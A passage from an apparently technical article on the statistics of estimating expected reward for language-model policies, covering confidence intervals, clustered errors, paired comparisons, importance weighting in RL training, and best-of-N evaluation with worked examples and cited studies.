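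The number of responses needed grows with the square of the reward's range, so a combined reward for correctness and format that runs from 0 to 2 needs about 73,800 responses for the same absolute error. Scores from a reward model usually have no fixed limits. Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez faced this problem in *Lightweight Monte Carlo Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (2014) when estimating rewards in simulated systems such as network protocols. They note that guaranteed limits may be too wide to be useful, and instead state the error as a percentage of the range. Taking the range from the sample is risky, though, because the most extreme scores may be too rare to appear in it.

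The normal approximation is unreliable for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of policies with known success rates. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The approximation is worst when the success rate is near 0 or 1. If a policy answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the estimated variance is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 1.

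For independent rewards of 0 or 1, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval. It contains every success rate $p$ for which the observed rate lies within $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$ of $p$. For 20 successes out of 20, it runs from 0.84 to 1. They also recommend a Bayesian interval that initially assumes all success rates are equally likely. For the same data, its lower end is also 0.84.

When scores are heavy-tailed, even a large sample can give a misleading estimate. Suppose a reward model scores 99.9% of a policy's responses at 1 and the remaining 0.1% at −99, so that $J = 0.9$. A sample of 500 responses has a 61% chance of containing none of the −99s. In that case the estimate is exactly 1 with a standard error of 0, and the sample gives no sign of the error. Legay and colleagues point out that the usual error bounds do not hold if the variance of the scores is infinite.

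### Prompts from the same source

A prompt set may contain many variants of one problem or several tasks from one software project. If each such source supplies $m$ prompts, the design effect applies again, with $m$ in place of $G$ and $\rho$ now the correlation between results on prompts from the same source.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested this formula on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates, with an automatic check of each answer. When each draw had 100 problems from 100 different templates, the success rate had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across draws. When each draw had ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. Qiu estimated the correlation within a template from separate pilot questions as 0.74. At that correlation, the formula predicts that the standard deviation should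 grow by a factor of 2.77, but Qiu measured 3.52 on held-out questions. The formula ignores that the draws came without replacement from a small pool of templates, which made the 100-template scores unusually stable. Correcting for this raised the prediction to 3.49.

The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks from 12 software repositories. Outcomes on tasks from the same repository had a correlation of only about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two repositories gave as precise an estimate as about 26 tasks drawn at random.

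*Clustered standard errors* correct for shared sources after the fact. If $c$ runs over the sources,

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{P}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (\bar r_i - \hat J)\Big)^2}.$$

When prompts from one source deviate from the mean in the same direction, their deviations add up before they are squared, and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error of an Anthropic model's score was three times the ordinary one. The correction needs a good number of sources. Qiu tried a similar method, resampling whole repositories, on sets of 40 coding tasks. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. Widening the ordinary intervals by a design effect taken from earlier systems' results restored coverage to 94–95%.

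### Comparing two policies

Most measurements of expected reward serve a comparison, such as whether a new checkpoint beats the last one. If both policies answer the same prompts, the developer can take the difference between their mean rewards on each prompt, $d_i = \bar r_i^A - \bar r_i^B$, and average the differences. The variance of this average is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{1}{P}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{G_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{G_B}\right), \qquad \omega^2 = \operatorname{Var}\big(V_A(x) - V_B(x)\big),$$

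where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the within-prompt variances of the two policies. The difficulty that a prompt poses to both policies cancels, and $\omega^2$ contains only the variation in how much one policy outdoes the other. With different prompts for each policy, the variances of $V_A$ and $V_B$ would both count in full.

Take the policy in the example and its older copy, which succeeds on the three types of prompt with probabilities 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. The true difference is 0.067. With 500 prompts per policy, its standard error is:

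| | One response per prompt | Eight responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts for each policy | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| The same prompts for both | 0.025 | 0.009 |

Pairing helps only modestly with one response per prompt, because most of the remaining noise comes from the responses. With eight responses per prompt, pairing more than halves the standard error. The two policies score low on the same prompts, so $\omega^2$ is only 0.002, and nearly all the noise left after pairing can be reduced by sampling more responses per prompt.

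With a Bradley-Terry reward model, each prompt's rewards have an arbitrary zero point, which adds to the between-prompt variance of any single policy's average. Comparing two policies on the same prompts also removes this noise, because the zero point cancels when their rewards are subtracted.

The standard error is calculated from the spread of the $d_i$, as it was from the spread of the $\bar r_i$ before. If some prompts come from the same source, the clustered formula applies with $d_i - \bar d$ in place of $\bar r_i - \hat J$.

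Before running a test, a developer can calculate how many prompts it needs. Miller's formula for detecting a true difference of $\delta$ is

$$P = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\big(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/G_A + \sigma_B^2/G_B\big)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and $\beta$ is the chance of missing a real one. For the usual values of 5% and 20%, $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ and $z_\beta = 0.84$. The variances have to come from earlier data. With the variances from the example, detecting a difference of 0.02 takes about 6,060 prompts with one response from each policy, or about 800 with eight. The total number of responses is similar in both cases, so for this comparison another response to the same prompt helps nearly as much as a response to a new one. If the policies differed in which prompts were hard for them, $\omega^2$ would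 be larger and new prompts would help more. In one of Miller's examples, $\omega^2$ is 1/9 and the responses add no noise. Detecting a difference of 0.03 then takes 969 prompts, and he suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark.

Comparing many policies raises the chance that some difference looks real by luck. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed published scores for nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. After a correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant. A paired test, which compares models question by question, might have found more of the gaps significant, but only the overall scores were public.

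Picking the highest-scoring of several checkpoints also biases its score upward, even though each estimate is unbiased. Suppose ten checkpoints have the same expected reward, and a developer measures each on its own sample of 500 prompts with a standard error of 0.022. The highest of the ten scores will exceed the true value by about 0.034 on average. Measuring the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts removes this bias.

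### How large the noise is in practice

How much it helps to sample several responses per prompt depends on how much of the noise comes from the responses and how much from the prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both for more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks that check correctness. In paired comparisons, where both models answer the same prompts, response noise was usually larger than prompt noise. On MATH500, which has 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to prompts was typically less than half the standard error due to responses. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the standard error of the difference between two models was typically 6 percentage points without pairing and 4 with it. Pairing combined with averaging over many responses per prompt reduced it to 1 or 2 points.

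The gap was wider for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, with prompt noise only about a sixth of response noise on SWE-bench Verified. In a paired comparison of single checkpoints, the runs differed by 1.7 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a real difference. Averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

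Wang also found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of a paired difference between two models with one response per question is close to that of one model's score, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, where $p$ is the success rate. This follows if the same questions are hard for models of similar ability and if most questions are either nearly always or nearly never solved. The exact assumption is that success probabilities follow a Beta$(p, 1-p)$ distribution, which puts half of the variance $p(1-p)$ between questions and half within them. Pairing removes the between-question half, and the two models' within-question halves add up to $p(1-p)$.

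The split between $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_w^2$ is easy to misjudge from a few responses per prompt. The variance of the prompt means averages $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/G$, so estimating $\sigma_b^2$ requires subtracting an estimate of $\sigma_w^2/G$. When Wang skipped this correction with five responses per question on MATH500, the estimates of paired prompt noise were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. All of Wang's data come from correctness checks, so the balance between the two variances may be different for reward-model scores.

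Published error bars often leave out part of the noise. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) studied tests in which one language model judges another's output. Conventional standard errors treat the judge and the wording of its instructions as fixed. In his safety and political-ideology applications, they were 53–70% smaller than standard errors that included these choices. Collecting more data made the conventional intervals less likely to contain the target. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the target was the average over three judges and five sets of instructions. A nominal 95% interval from one judge and one set of instructions had reasonable coverage with 100 matches but contained the target only 78% of the time with 2,000, because it was narrowing around that one judge's average.

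How much of the disagreement between judges counts as error depends on what the developer wants to measure. Because one fixed reward model defines $J$, disagreement with other judges doesn't contribute to the sampling error in $\hat J$. It does matter when a developer presents the score as a general measure of safety or helpfulness. It may matter less when comparing scores from the same judge. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used the same AI judge on two models before and after fine-tuning, and found that most of the noise came from the models' own variability.

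Some benchmarks report even narrower intervals, which account only for variation between repeated runs on the same tasks. On the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, such intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also included variation between tasks and between the programs that run the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

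### Using the probabilities of unsampled tokens

A sampled response uses one token at each step, but the policy computes a probability for every possible token. If the answer is a single token, as on a multiple-choice test, sampling is unnecessary. The probability of the correct token is the prompt's value, and Miller recommends using it as the score, which removes the within-prompt variance.

Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, extend this idea to longer responses. Their method needs a *potential*, a function $\phi$ that assigns a number to every partial response. Let $s_t$ be the text after $t$ tokens, with $s_0$ empty and $s_T$ the finished response including its end marker, and set $\phi(s_T) = r(x,y)$. The reward is then the starting potential plus all the changes along the way:

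$$r(x,y) = \phi(s_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\phi(s_t) - \phi(s_{t-1})\big].$$

The potential estimator replaces each change with its average over all the tokens $a$ that could have come next:

$$\tilde r = \phi(s_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid x, s_{t-1})\,\phi(s_{t-1}a) - \phi(s_{t-1})\Big].$$

Given the text so far, a change and its replacement have the same mean. The average of $\tilde r$ over many responses is therefore an unbiased estimate of expected reward, whatever potential the developer picks, provided the sum of the changes has a finite mean.

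Suppose a policy solves a problem by method A or method B, choosing each half the time. Method A gives the right answer with probability 0.9 and method B with probability 0.1, so the expected reward is 0.5 and the variance of a single reward is 0.25. Let the potential be 0.5 at the start, 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B. The opening step contributes $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 - 0.5 = 0$. The next step contributes $0.9 - 0.8 = 0.1$ after A and $0.1 - 0.2 = -0.1$ after B. Adding these contributions to the starting potential of 0.5 gives an estimate of 0.6 or 0.4 with equal probability, which has the correct mean of 0.5 and a variance of only 0.01. The slight errors in the potentials of 0.8 and 0.2 add variance but no bias. With the correct potentials of 0.9 and 0.1, the estimate would always be 0.5.

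Re and colleagues prove the general result that the variance is zero when $\phi$ is the expected reward given the text so far, which is the value of the partial response. Nobody knows this value in advance, but for quantities that are sums over tokens, such as entropy or the KL divergence, the running total is a convenient substitute. The method reduced the variance in all 56 combinations of model pairs and quantities of this kind, in the best case by as much as using 17 times as many samples would, though it increased the variance on some individual prompts. Mixing the potential estimate with the plain one in the best proportion prevents these increases, but the developer has to estimate that proportion.

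A reward model or verifier scores only the finished response, so there is no running total to use. The developer can always set the potential to zero until the end, but this helps little because it uses only the probability of stopping at each point. For a general reward, the developer has to learn a potential that predicts the final reward from a partial response. Training it on the same responses it helps score can bring back bias. Re and colleagues avoid this with *cross-fitting*, which divides the responses into groups and scores each group with a potential trained on the others.

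Their gains were smaller where no running total was available. When they estimated how often a detector would recognise watermarked text, an approximate formula for the potential cut the variance by a median of 36%. When they estimated the distribution of a readability score, choosing among candidate potentials that included learned ones cut the variance by a median of 12% relative to an existing reweighting method. That reduction was equivalent to adding about 900,000 generations to an experiment with 6.7 million. None of their experiments estimated a reward-model score or a verifier's success rate, so the gain for RLHF rewards is unknown. The method also needs the policy's full next-token probabilities and a potential that is quick enough to evaluate for every possible next token.

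Even a perfect potential removes only the within-prompt variance. In the three-type example, with 500 prompts and one response each, it would lower the standard error from 0.022 to 0.015, which is also the standard error with unlimited responses per prompt. Cutting the within-prompt variance by 12% would lower the standard error only to 0.0216, and a developer could achieve the same reduction by adding about 37 prompts.

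## Can responses from one policy measure another?

A developer can estimate one policy's expected reward from another policy's responses by giving more weight to those the first policy is more likely to write than the second. This technique, *importance sampling*, is unbiased and needs no new responses. For long responses, however, a few very large weights can dominate the average, so training systems use approximate weights, which introduces some bias.

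### Reweighting old responses

Let $\mu$ be the policy that wrote the responses and $\pi$ the policy to be measured. Multiplying and dividing by $\mu(y \mid x)$ in the definition of expected reward gives

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \mu}\big[w(x,y)\, r(x,y)\big], \qquad w(x,y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}.$$

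The weight $w$ is the *importance ratio*. With one response to each of $N$ prompts, the estimator and its variance are

$$\hat J_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N w_i r_i, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat J_{\text{IS}}) = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[w^2 r^2] - J(\pi)^2\Big).$$

The estimator is unbiased as long as $\mu$ can write every response that earns a reward under $\pi$.

In the earlier example, the current policy answers easy prompts correctly with probability 0.9 and its older copy with probability 0.8. Suppose each of these prompts has only one right response and one wrong one. A right response from the older copy then has weight $0.9/0.8 = 1.125$, and a wrong one has weight $0.1/0.2 = 0.5$. The weighted reward averages $0.8 \times 1.125 = 0.9$, which matches the current policy's expected reward. Its variance is 0.2025, compared with 0.09 for the reward of a fresh response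 from the current policy, so the developer needs 2.25 times as many old responses as fresh ones for the same precision.

Old responses can also be more informative than fresh ones. Re and colleagues show that the best source of responses would produce each one with probability proportional to $\pi(y \mid x)\,|r(x,y)|$. For a single prompt and a reward of 0 or 1, this source produces only correct responses, and every weighted reward equals the success rate. Nobody can use it in practice, because calculating the weights requires knowing the success rate. A practical alternative is to divide the sum of the weighted rewards by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$, which adds a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows. In the example, this method lowers the variance per response to about 0.05, less than for fresh responses, because the older copy fails twice as often and so supplies more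 of the rare failures.

A common measure of how uneven the weights are is the *effective sample size*,

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size (ESS) equals $N$, the number of responses, when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stable Asynchrony* that a weighted average is about as noisy as an ordinary average of ESS responses, provided the weights are only weakly related to the quantity being averaged.

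### Why long responses are a problem

The importance ratio of a response is the product of its token ratios,

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})},$$

so small differences between the policies compound. If the token ratios are independent and $\chi_t^2$ is the variance of $\rho_t$, then $\operatorname{Var}(w) = \prod_t (1 + \chi_t^2) - 1$, according to Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*.

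Suppose the log of each token ratio varies independently with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.05$, so that the two policies typically differ by about 5% in the probability of a sampled token. Over $T$ tokens, $\log w$ has variance $T\sigma^2$ and is approximately normal. The weights must average one, which sets the mean of $\log w$ at $-T\sigma^2/2$. The mean squared weight is then $e^{T\sigma^2}$, and for a large sample

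$$\frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{N} \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]} = e^{-T\sigma^2}.$$

| Tokens in the response | Effective share of the sample | Median weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 8% | 0.29 |
| 2,000 | 0.7% | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | about one part in 70 billion | 0.000004 |

At 10,000 tokens, the weights still average one in expectation, but that average comes almost entirely from responses too rare to appear in any practical sample. The estimator is still unbiased, but almost every estimate would be far too low. Keeping an effective share of 8% at this length would require a $\sigma$ of about 0.016. Real token ratios are neither independent nor equally variable, so the table shows how fast the problem grows but does not predict any particular system's sample size.

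### Approximate weights for training

This problem arises in training when rollouts come from an older policy. It also arises when the versions match, because the programs, or engines, used for generation and training assign different probabilities to the same tokens. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that this gap is especially large in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, so a rounding difference can change which ones are used. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes systems that knowingly widen the gap by generating text with less precise arithmetic to save time. The same corrections apply in all these cases, using the probabilities recorded during generation as $\mu$.

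Many systems multiply each token's contribution to the update by that token's ratio $\rho_t$ alone. This corrects for the choice of token but not for the text before it, which still comes from $\mu$. Suppose the older policy is the one from the earlier two-method example, which chooses A or B equally often and succeeds with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. The current policy chooses A with probability 0.8 and always succeeds after it, so its expected reward is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. The token-level calculation starts from the older policy's 0.5 and adds 0.24 for choosing A more often, assuming the old success rates. It then adds $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$ for succeeding more often after A, assuming the old frequency of A, for a total of 0.79. The missing 0.03 is the product of the increases in A's frequency and its success rate, $0.3 \times 0.1$.

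This bias is small when the policies are close. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounds it by $2A_{\max}\big(\sum_t \varepsilon_t\big)^2$, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage under the old policy and $\varepsilon_t$ is the largest total probability that the two policies place differently at position $t$. If $\varepsilon_t$ is 0.0001 throughout a 1,000-token response, the bias is at most $0.02A_{\max}$. In the example with $\sigma = 0.05$, $\varepsilon_t$ is at least about 0.02, so the bound is at least about $800A_{\max}$, which is too large to be useful. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) instead describes the trade-off as a choice between token ratios, which give an unbiased gradient for a different objective, and whole-response ratios, which give an unbiased gradient for the intended one.

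Zhang and colleagues propose a compromise that weights each token by the product of the ratios up to and including that token. Given the text so far, the ratios of later tokens average one, so including them adds variance without correcting anything. The gradient is unbiased if each token's advantage depends only on the text up to that token. But in their experiments, every token received the advantage of the finished response, including later text written by the older policy, so the guarantee of unbiasedness does not strictly apply.

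GSPO, another training algorithm, uses the $T$-th root of the whole-response ratio, which is the geometric mean of the token ratios. In the 1,000-token example, taking the root shrinks the standard deviation of the log weight from 1.58 to 0.0016. Almost every response then has a weight close to one, so the variance is low, but the weights hardly correct for the difference between the policies.

PPO limits the effect of the ratio instead. For a token with advantage $\hat A_t$, the objective that Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, give is equivalent to

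$$\begin{cases} \hat A_t \,\min(1+\epsilon,\; \rho_t) & \text{if } \hat A_t \ge 0, \\ \hat A_t \,\max(1-\epsilon,\; \rho_t) & \text{if } \hat A_t < 0. \end{cases}$$

PPO therefore *clips* the ratio from above when the advantage is positive and from below when it is negative. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops influencing the update once it is more than 1.2 times as probable as when the old policy sampled it. A token with a negative advantage stops doing so once its ratio falls below 0.8. This slows the policy's drift from the old one, but the update no longer follows the gradient of expected reward, because it ignores tokens that have already moved far enough in the desired direction. Clipping also leaves some large weights unchanged, such as the weight of 5 on a token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 5.

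*Truncation* caps every weight at some $c$, and *masking* sets weights outside a chosen range to zero. Systems apply either method to token ratios or to whole-response ratios. Wei and colleagues, for example, mask tokens with ratios outside the range 0.5 to 5 in their language-model runs. In the 1,000-token example, capping the whole-response ratio at 8 affects only 1.8% of responses, but it cuts the mean squared weight from 12.2 to 2.9 and the mean weight from 1 to 0.84. Masking the same responses instead gives a mean squared weight of 1.8 and a mean weight of 0.70. If the true expected reward were 0.5 and rewards were unrelated to the weights, the estimates would average 0.42 with truncation and 0.35 with masking. The shortfall is probably larger in training, because training makes good responses more probable, so the responses with the largest ratios tend to be better than average.

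### How well the approximations work

Yu and colleagues compared these methods for mismatched engines. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with rewards from a verifier. The table shows accuracy averaged over five mathematics benchmarks and three training runs.

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
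| Exact token ratio | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Token truncation at 2 | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Token masking | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Whole-response truncation | 32.3% | 36.0% | 69.0% |
| Whole-response masking | 31.2% | 36.1% | 68.7% |
| Geometric mean (GSPO) | 28.9% | 36.5% | 69.2% |
| Cap that depends on the token's probability | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

The last row is Yu and colleagues' own method. The same disagreement between engines changes the ratio much more for an improbable token than for a nearly certain one, so a fixed cap mostly affects improbable tokens. Their cap is $1 + 2.3(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability in the training engine. It allows a ratio of up to 3.07 when $p = 0.1$ but only 1.23 when $p = 0.9$. Many gaps between methods are no larger than the variation between runs of the same method, especially on the two stronger models.

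The evidence against raising small ratios is clearer. In one trained model, ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance in token ratios. When Yu and colleagues also raised the smallest ratios, the Qwen1.5 model's average accuracy fell from 34.8% to 6.0%, below the 28.9% it had before training.

Fixed limits can fail when rollouts are stale. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with a verifier and rollouts up to ten updates old. They used whole-response truncation at 8, which had delayed collapse longest in their tests of truncation and masking. The effective sample size still collapsed, and training reward and accuracy then dropped sharply. In a test on GSM8K with rollouts up to twelve updates old, whole-response masking discarded nearly every response, so the policy had almost nothing to learn from. That test was deliberately severe, using hardware that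 widens the mismatch between engines.

Huang and colleagues then took smaller steps when the effective sample size fell and subtracted a reference value from the rewards to reduce variance. With these changes, the 7B model reached 71.6% on MATH-500 in 92.8 GPU hours, compared with 72.0% in 134.4 GPU hours when every rollout came from the current policy. Lowering the learning rate for the whole run also made training more stable, but it slowed progress and reduced final accuracy.

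Some failures take longer to appear. Hu and colleagues combined token ratios with a test that drops a whole response if the probabilities of its tokens have changed too much on average. With rollouts about four updates old, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained stably for 6,000 updates, and its average accuracy on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 21.7% to 33.7%. When they masked individual tokens instead, training collapsed after about 1,200 updates. Without any such test, accuracy stopped improving after about 4,000 updates. Huang and colleagues' runs lasted at most 400 updates, which was too short to show such slow failures. The threshold also matters. In earlier runs, Hu and colleagues required the geometric-mean ratio to lie between 0.999 and 1.001, which rejected up to 99% of the data, and training collapsed.

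Simple comparisons can exaggerate the harm from staleness. In *DORA* (2026), a study of a system that generates and trains at the same time, fresh rollouts succeeded 58.9% of the time and rollouts one update old succeeded 55.6% of the time. The stale responses were also 47% longer at the median. Hard problems take longer to answer, so their rollouts are more likely to finish after the next update. Among problems of similar difficulty, the difference in success rate disappeared. Importance ratios would not correct for this selection, because they require a random sample of the old policy's responses. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulated a training system with this link between length and staleness, and capping the weights of a whole group of responses outperformed the other methods tested.

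### Adding a reward prediction

Sometimes a developer can generate new responses cheaply but has rewards only for old ones, for example because the rewards are human ratings. A model $\hat r(x,y)$ that predicts the rating could score the new policy's responses, but its errors would bias the estimate. The *doubly robust* estimator uses the ratings of old responses to correct those errors:

$$\hat J_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_i)}[\hat r(x_i,y)] + w_i\big(r_i - \hat r(x_i,y_i)\big)\Big].$$

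The first term is the average predicted reward for the new policy's responses. The second term estimates the average prediction error on those responses by weighting the errors on the old policy's responses by their importance ratios. If the ratios are correct, the two terms add up to the true expected reward on average, no matter how poor the predictions are. If the predictions are correct on average for every response, the second term averages zero even when the ratios are wrong.

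If the model predicts 0.8 for the right response and 0.1 for the wrong one on the easy prompts, its average prediction for the current policy is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.73$, which is 0.17 too low. The correction is $1.125 \times 0.2 = 0.225$ after a right response from the older copy and $0.5 \times (-0.1) = -0.05$ after a wrong one. It averages $0.8 \times 0.225 - 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.17$, exactly the missing amount. The variance is 0.012, compared with 0.2025 for importance sampling alone, because the weights multiply small prediction errors instead of whole rewards.

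### Best-of-N: a policy built from another's samples

Best-of-N sampling defines a new policy that draws several responses from the old one and returns the highest-scoring response, so we can simulate it using only a pool of the old policy's responses. Since $N$ already stands for the total number of responses, let $k$ be the number of candidates in each draw.

Suppose a developer has $M$ responses to a prompt, with a score and a true reward for each. Picking the best of the first $k$ would give one noisy result and waste the rest. It is better to average the reward of the winner over every possible subset of $k$ responses. Nobody has to list the subsets. If $r_{(j)}$ is the reward of the response with the $j$-th lowest score, that response wins whenever the other $k-1$ members of the subset come from the $j-1$ responses below it. Without ties, the average is therefore

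$$\hat V_k = \sum_{j=k}^{M} \frac{\binom{j-1}{k-1}}{\binom{M}{k}}\; r_{(j)}.$$

Each subset has the same distribution as $k$ fresh responses, so the estimator is unbiased, and the same pool can serve for every $k$ up to $M$. This saves a lot of computation when $k$ is large. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used about 700 GPU hours to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. But as $k$ approaches $M$, the estimate depends on fewer top-scoring responses, and at $k = M$ on just one. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, found that this reliance on one response made best-of-N results an unstable way to compare reward models. They instead average the quality of a top-scoring fraction of the responses.

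When a verifier does the choosing, the best of $k$ is correct if any of the $k$ is correct. This probability, success-in-$k$ (often written pass@k), is a standard measure for mathematics and programming. If $c$ of the $M$ responses are correct, the estimator becomes

$$1 - \frac{\binom{M-c}{k}}{\binom{M}{k}}.$$

If 2 of 10 responses are correct and $k = 5$, then 56 of the 252 possible subsets of 5 responses contain no correct response, so the estimate is $1 - 56/252 = 0.778$. The plug-in formula, which uses the observed success rate as $p$ in $1 - (1-p)^k$, gives $1 - 0.8^5 = 0.672$.

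If the true success rate is 0.2, the correct answer is 0.672. The plug-in formula gives this value when two of the ten responses are correct, but the number of correct responses varies between samples. Over all samples of ten, the subset estimator averages 0.672 and the plug-in formula only 0.594. The plug-in average is too low because the curve $1-(1-p)^k$ flattens as $p$ rises, so samples with too few successes lower the estimate more than samples with too many raise it.

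### Score ranks in place of probabilities

The subset estimator needs the true reward of every response in the pool, but a company using another firm's model may have only one user rating per prompt, for the response the user saw. If the provider returns text without probabilities, the company also cannot calculate importance ratios in the usual way. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues solve this problem in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* by deriving the ratio from the response's rank.

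Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a fresh response to the same prompt scores lower than $y$. Best-of-N returns $y$ if one of the $k$ candidates is $y$ and the other $k-1$ score lower. There are $k$ positions in which $y$ could appear, so when ties are negligible,

$$w_k(y) = \frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = k\,F(y)^{k-1},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the best-of-N policy. With four candidates, a response that outscores 90% of others has a weight of $4 \times 0.9^3 = 2.9$, and a median response has a weight of 0.5. The weight can never exceed $k$, however long the response is. To estimate it, the company generates $M$ extra responses and scores them without rating them. If $L$ of them score lower than the rated response, the estimate is

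$$\hat w_k = k\,\binom{L}{k-1}\bigg/\binom{M}{k-1},$$

or $k$ times the share of subsets of $k-1$ responses in which every response scores lower. This is unbiased, whereas raising $L/M$ to the power $k-1$ would generally not be. Schweisthal and colleagues put these weights into the doubly robust formula and use the same extra responses to average the predicted rewards.

Large values of $k$ are still hard to evaluate, because best-of-N then returns responses that the original policy rarely writes. The mean squared weight is $k^2/(2k-1)$, so the effective share of the sample is about $2/k$. With 3,973 rated responses and $k = 256$, this predicts an effective sample size of about 31. Schweisthal and colleagues measured about 25 on GSM8K.

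For those tests, they stored 512 responses to each prompt from three language models, scored them with two reward models, and revealed the correctness of one response per prompt. They repeated this 500 times and compared the estimates with the accuracy calculated from all the stored responses. At $k = 256$, the three estimators performed as follows across the six combinations of language model and reward model:

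| Estimator | Size of the bias | Root mean squared error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted rewards only | 0.013–0.097 | 0.013–0.097 | 0% |
| Weighted rewards only | 0.001–0.010 | 0.156–0.198 | 92–95% |
| Doubly robust | 0.002–0.008 | 0.040–0.102 | 75–90% |

The doubly robust estimator had little bias and was much more precise than weighting alone, but its typical error was still 4 to 10 percentage points of accuracy. Its intervals were also too narrow, although coverage was close to 95% for most smaller values of $k$. Predictions alone had the lowest total error at $k = 256$ in all six combinations, because their constant bias was smaller than the scatter of the other two estimators. But their intervals never contained the true accuracy, so a developer would have had no warning of the bias.

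These errors matter when a developer uses the estimates to choose $k$, because accuracy can fall at large $k$ while the reward model's scores keep rising. For Qwen3.5-4B with the weaker of the two reward models, the best choice was $k = 1$, which means no selection. Picking the $k$ with the highest doubly robust estimate reduced accuracy in 73% of repetitions. Schweisthal and colleagues' safer rule chooses a larger $k$ only when a lower confidence bound on the improvement is above zero. This rule reduced accuracy in 14% of repetitions. The bound is meant to keep that figure below about 5% in large samples, but its intervals were too narrow because there were so few effective responses at large $k$.

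## How do sampled rewards become a policy update?

For each sampled response, a developer can compute the change in parameters that would make the response more probable. Weighting these changes by the rewards and averaging them gives an unbiased but very noisy estimate of the policy gradient. Many algorithms reduce the noise by comparing each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. GRPO also divides by the spread of these rewards, which changes what training maximises.

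### The score-function identity

On a single prompt, the expected reward is $V(x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$. The rewards do not depend on the parameters, so

$$\nabla_\theta V(x) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\; r(x,y).$$

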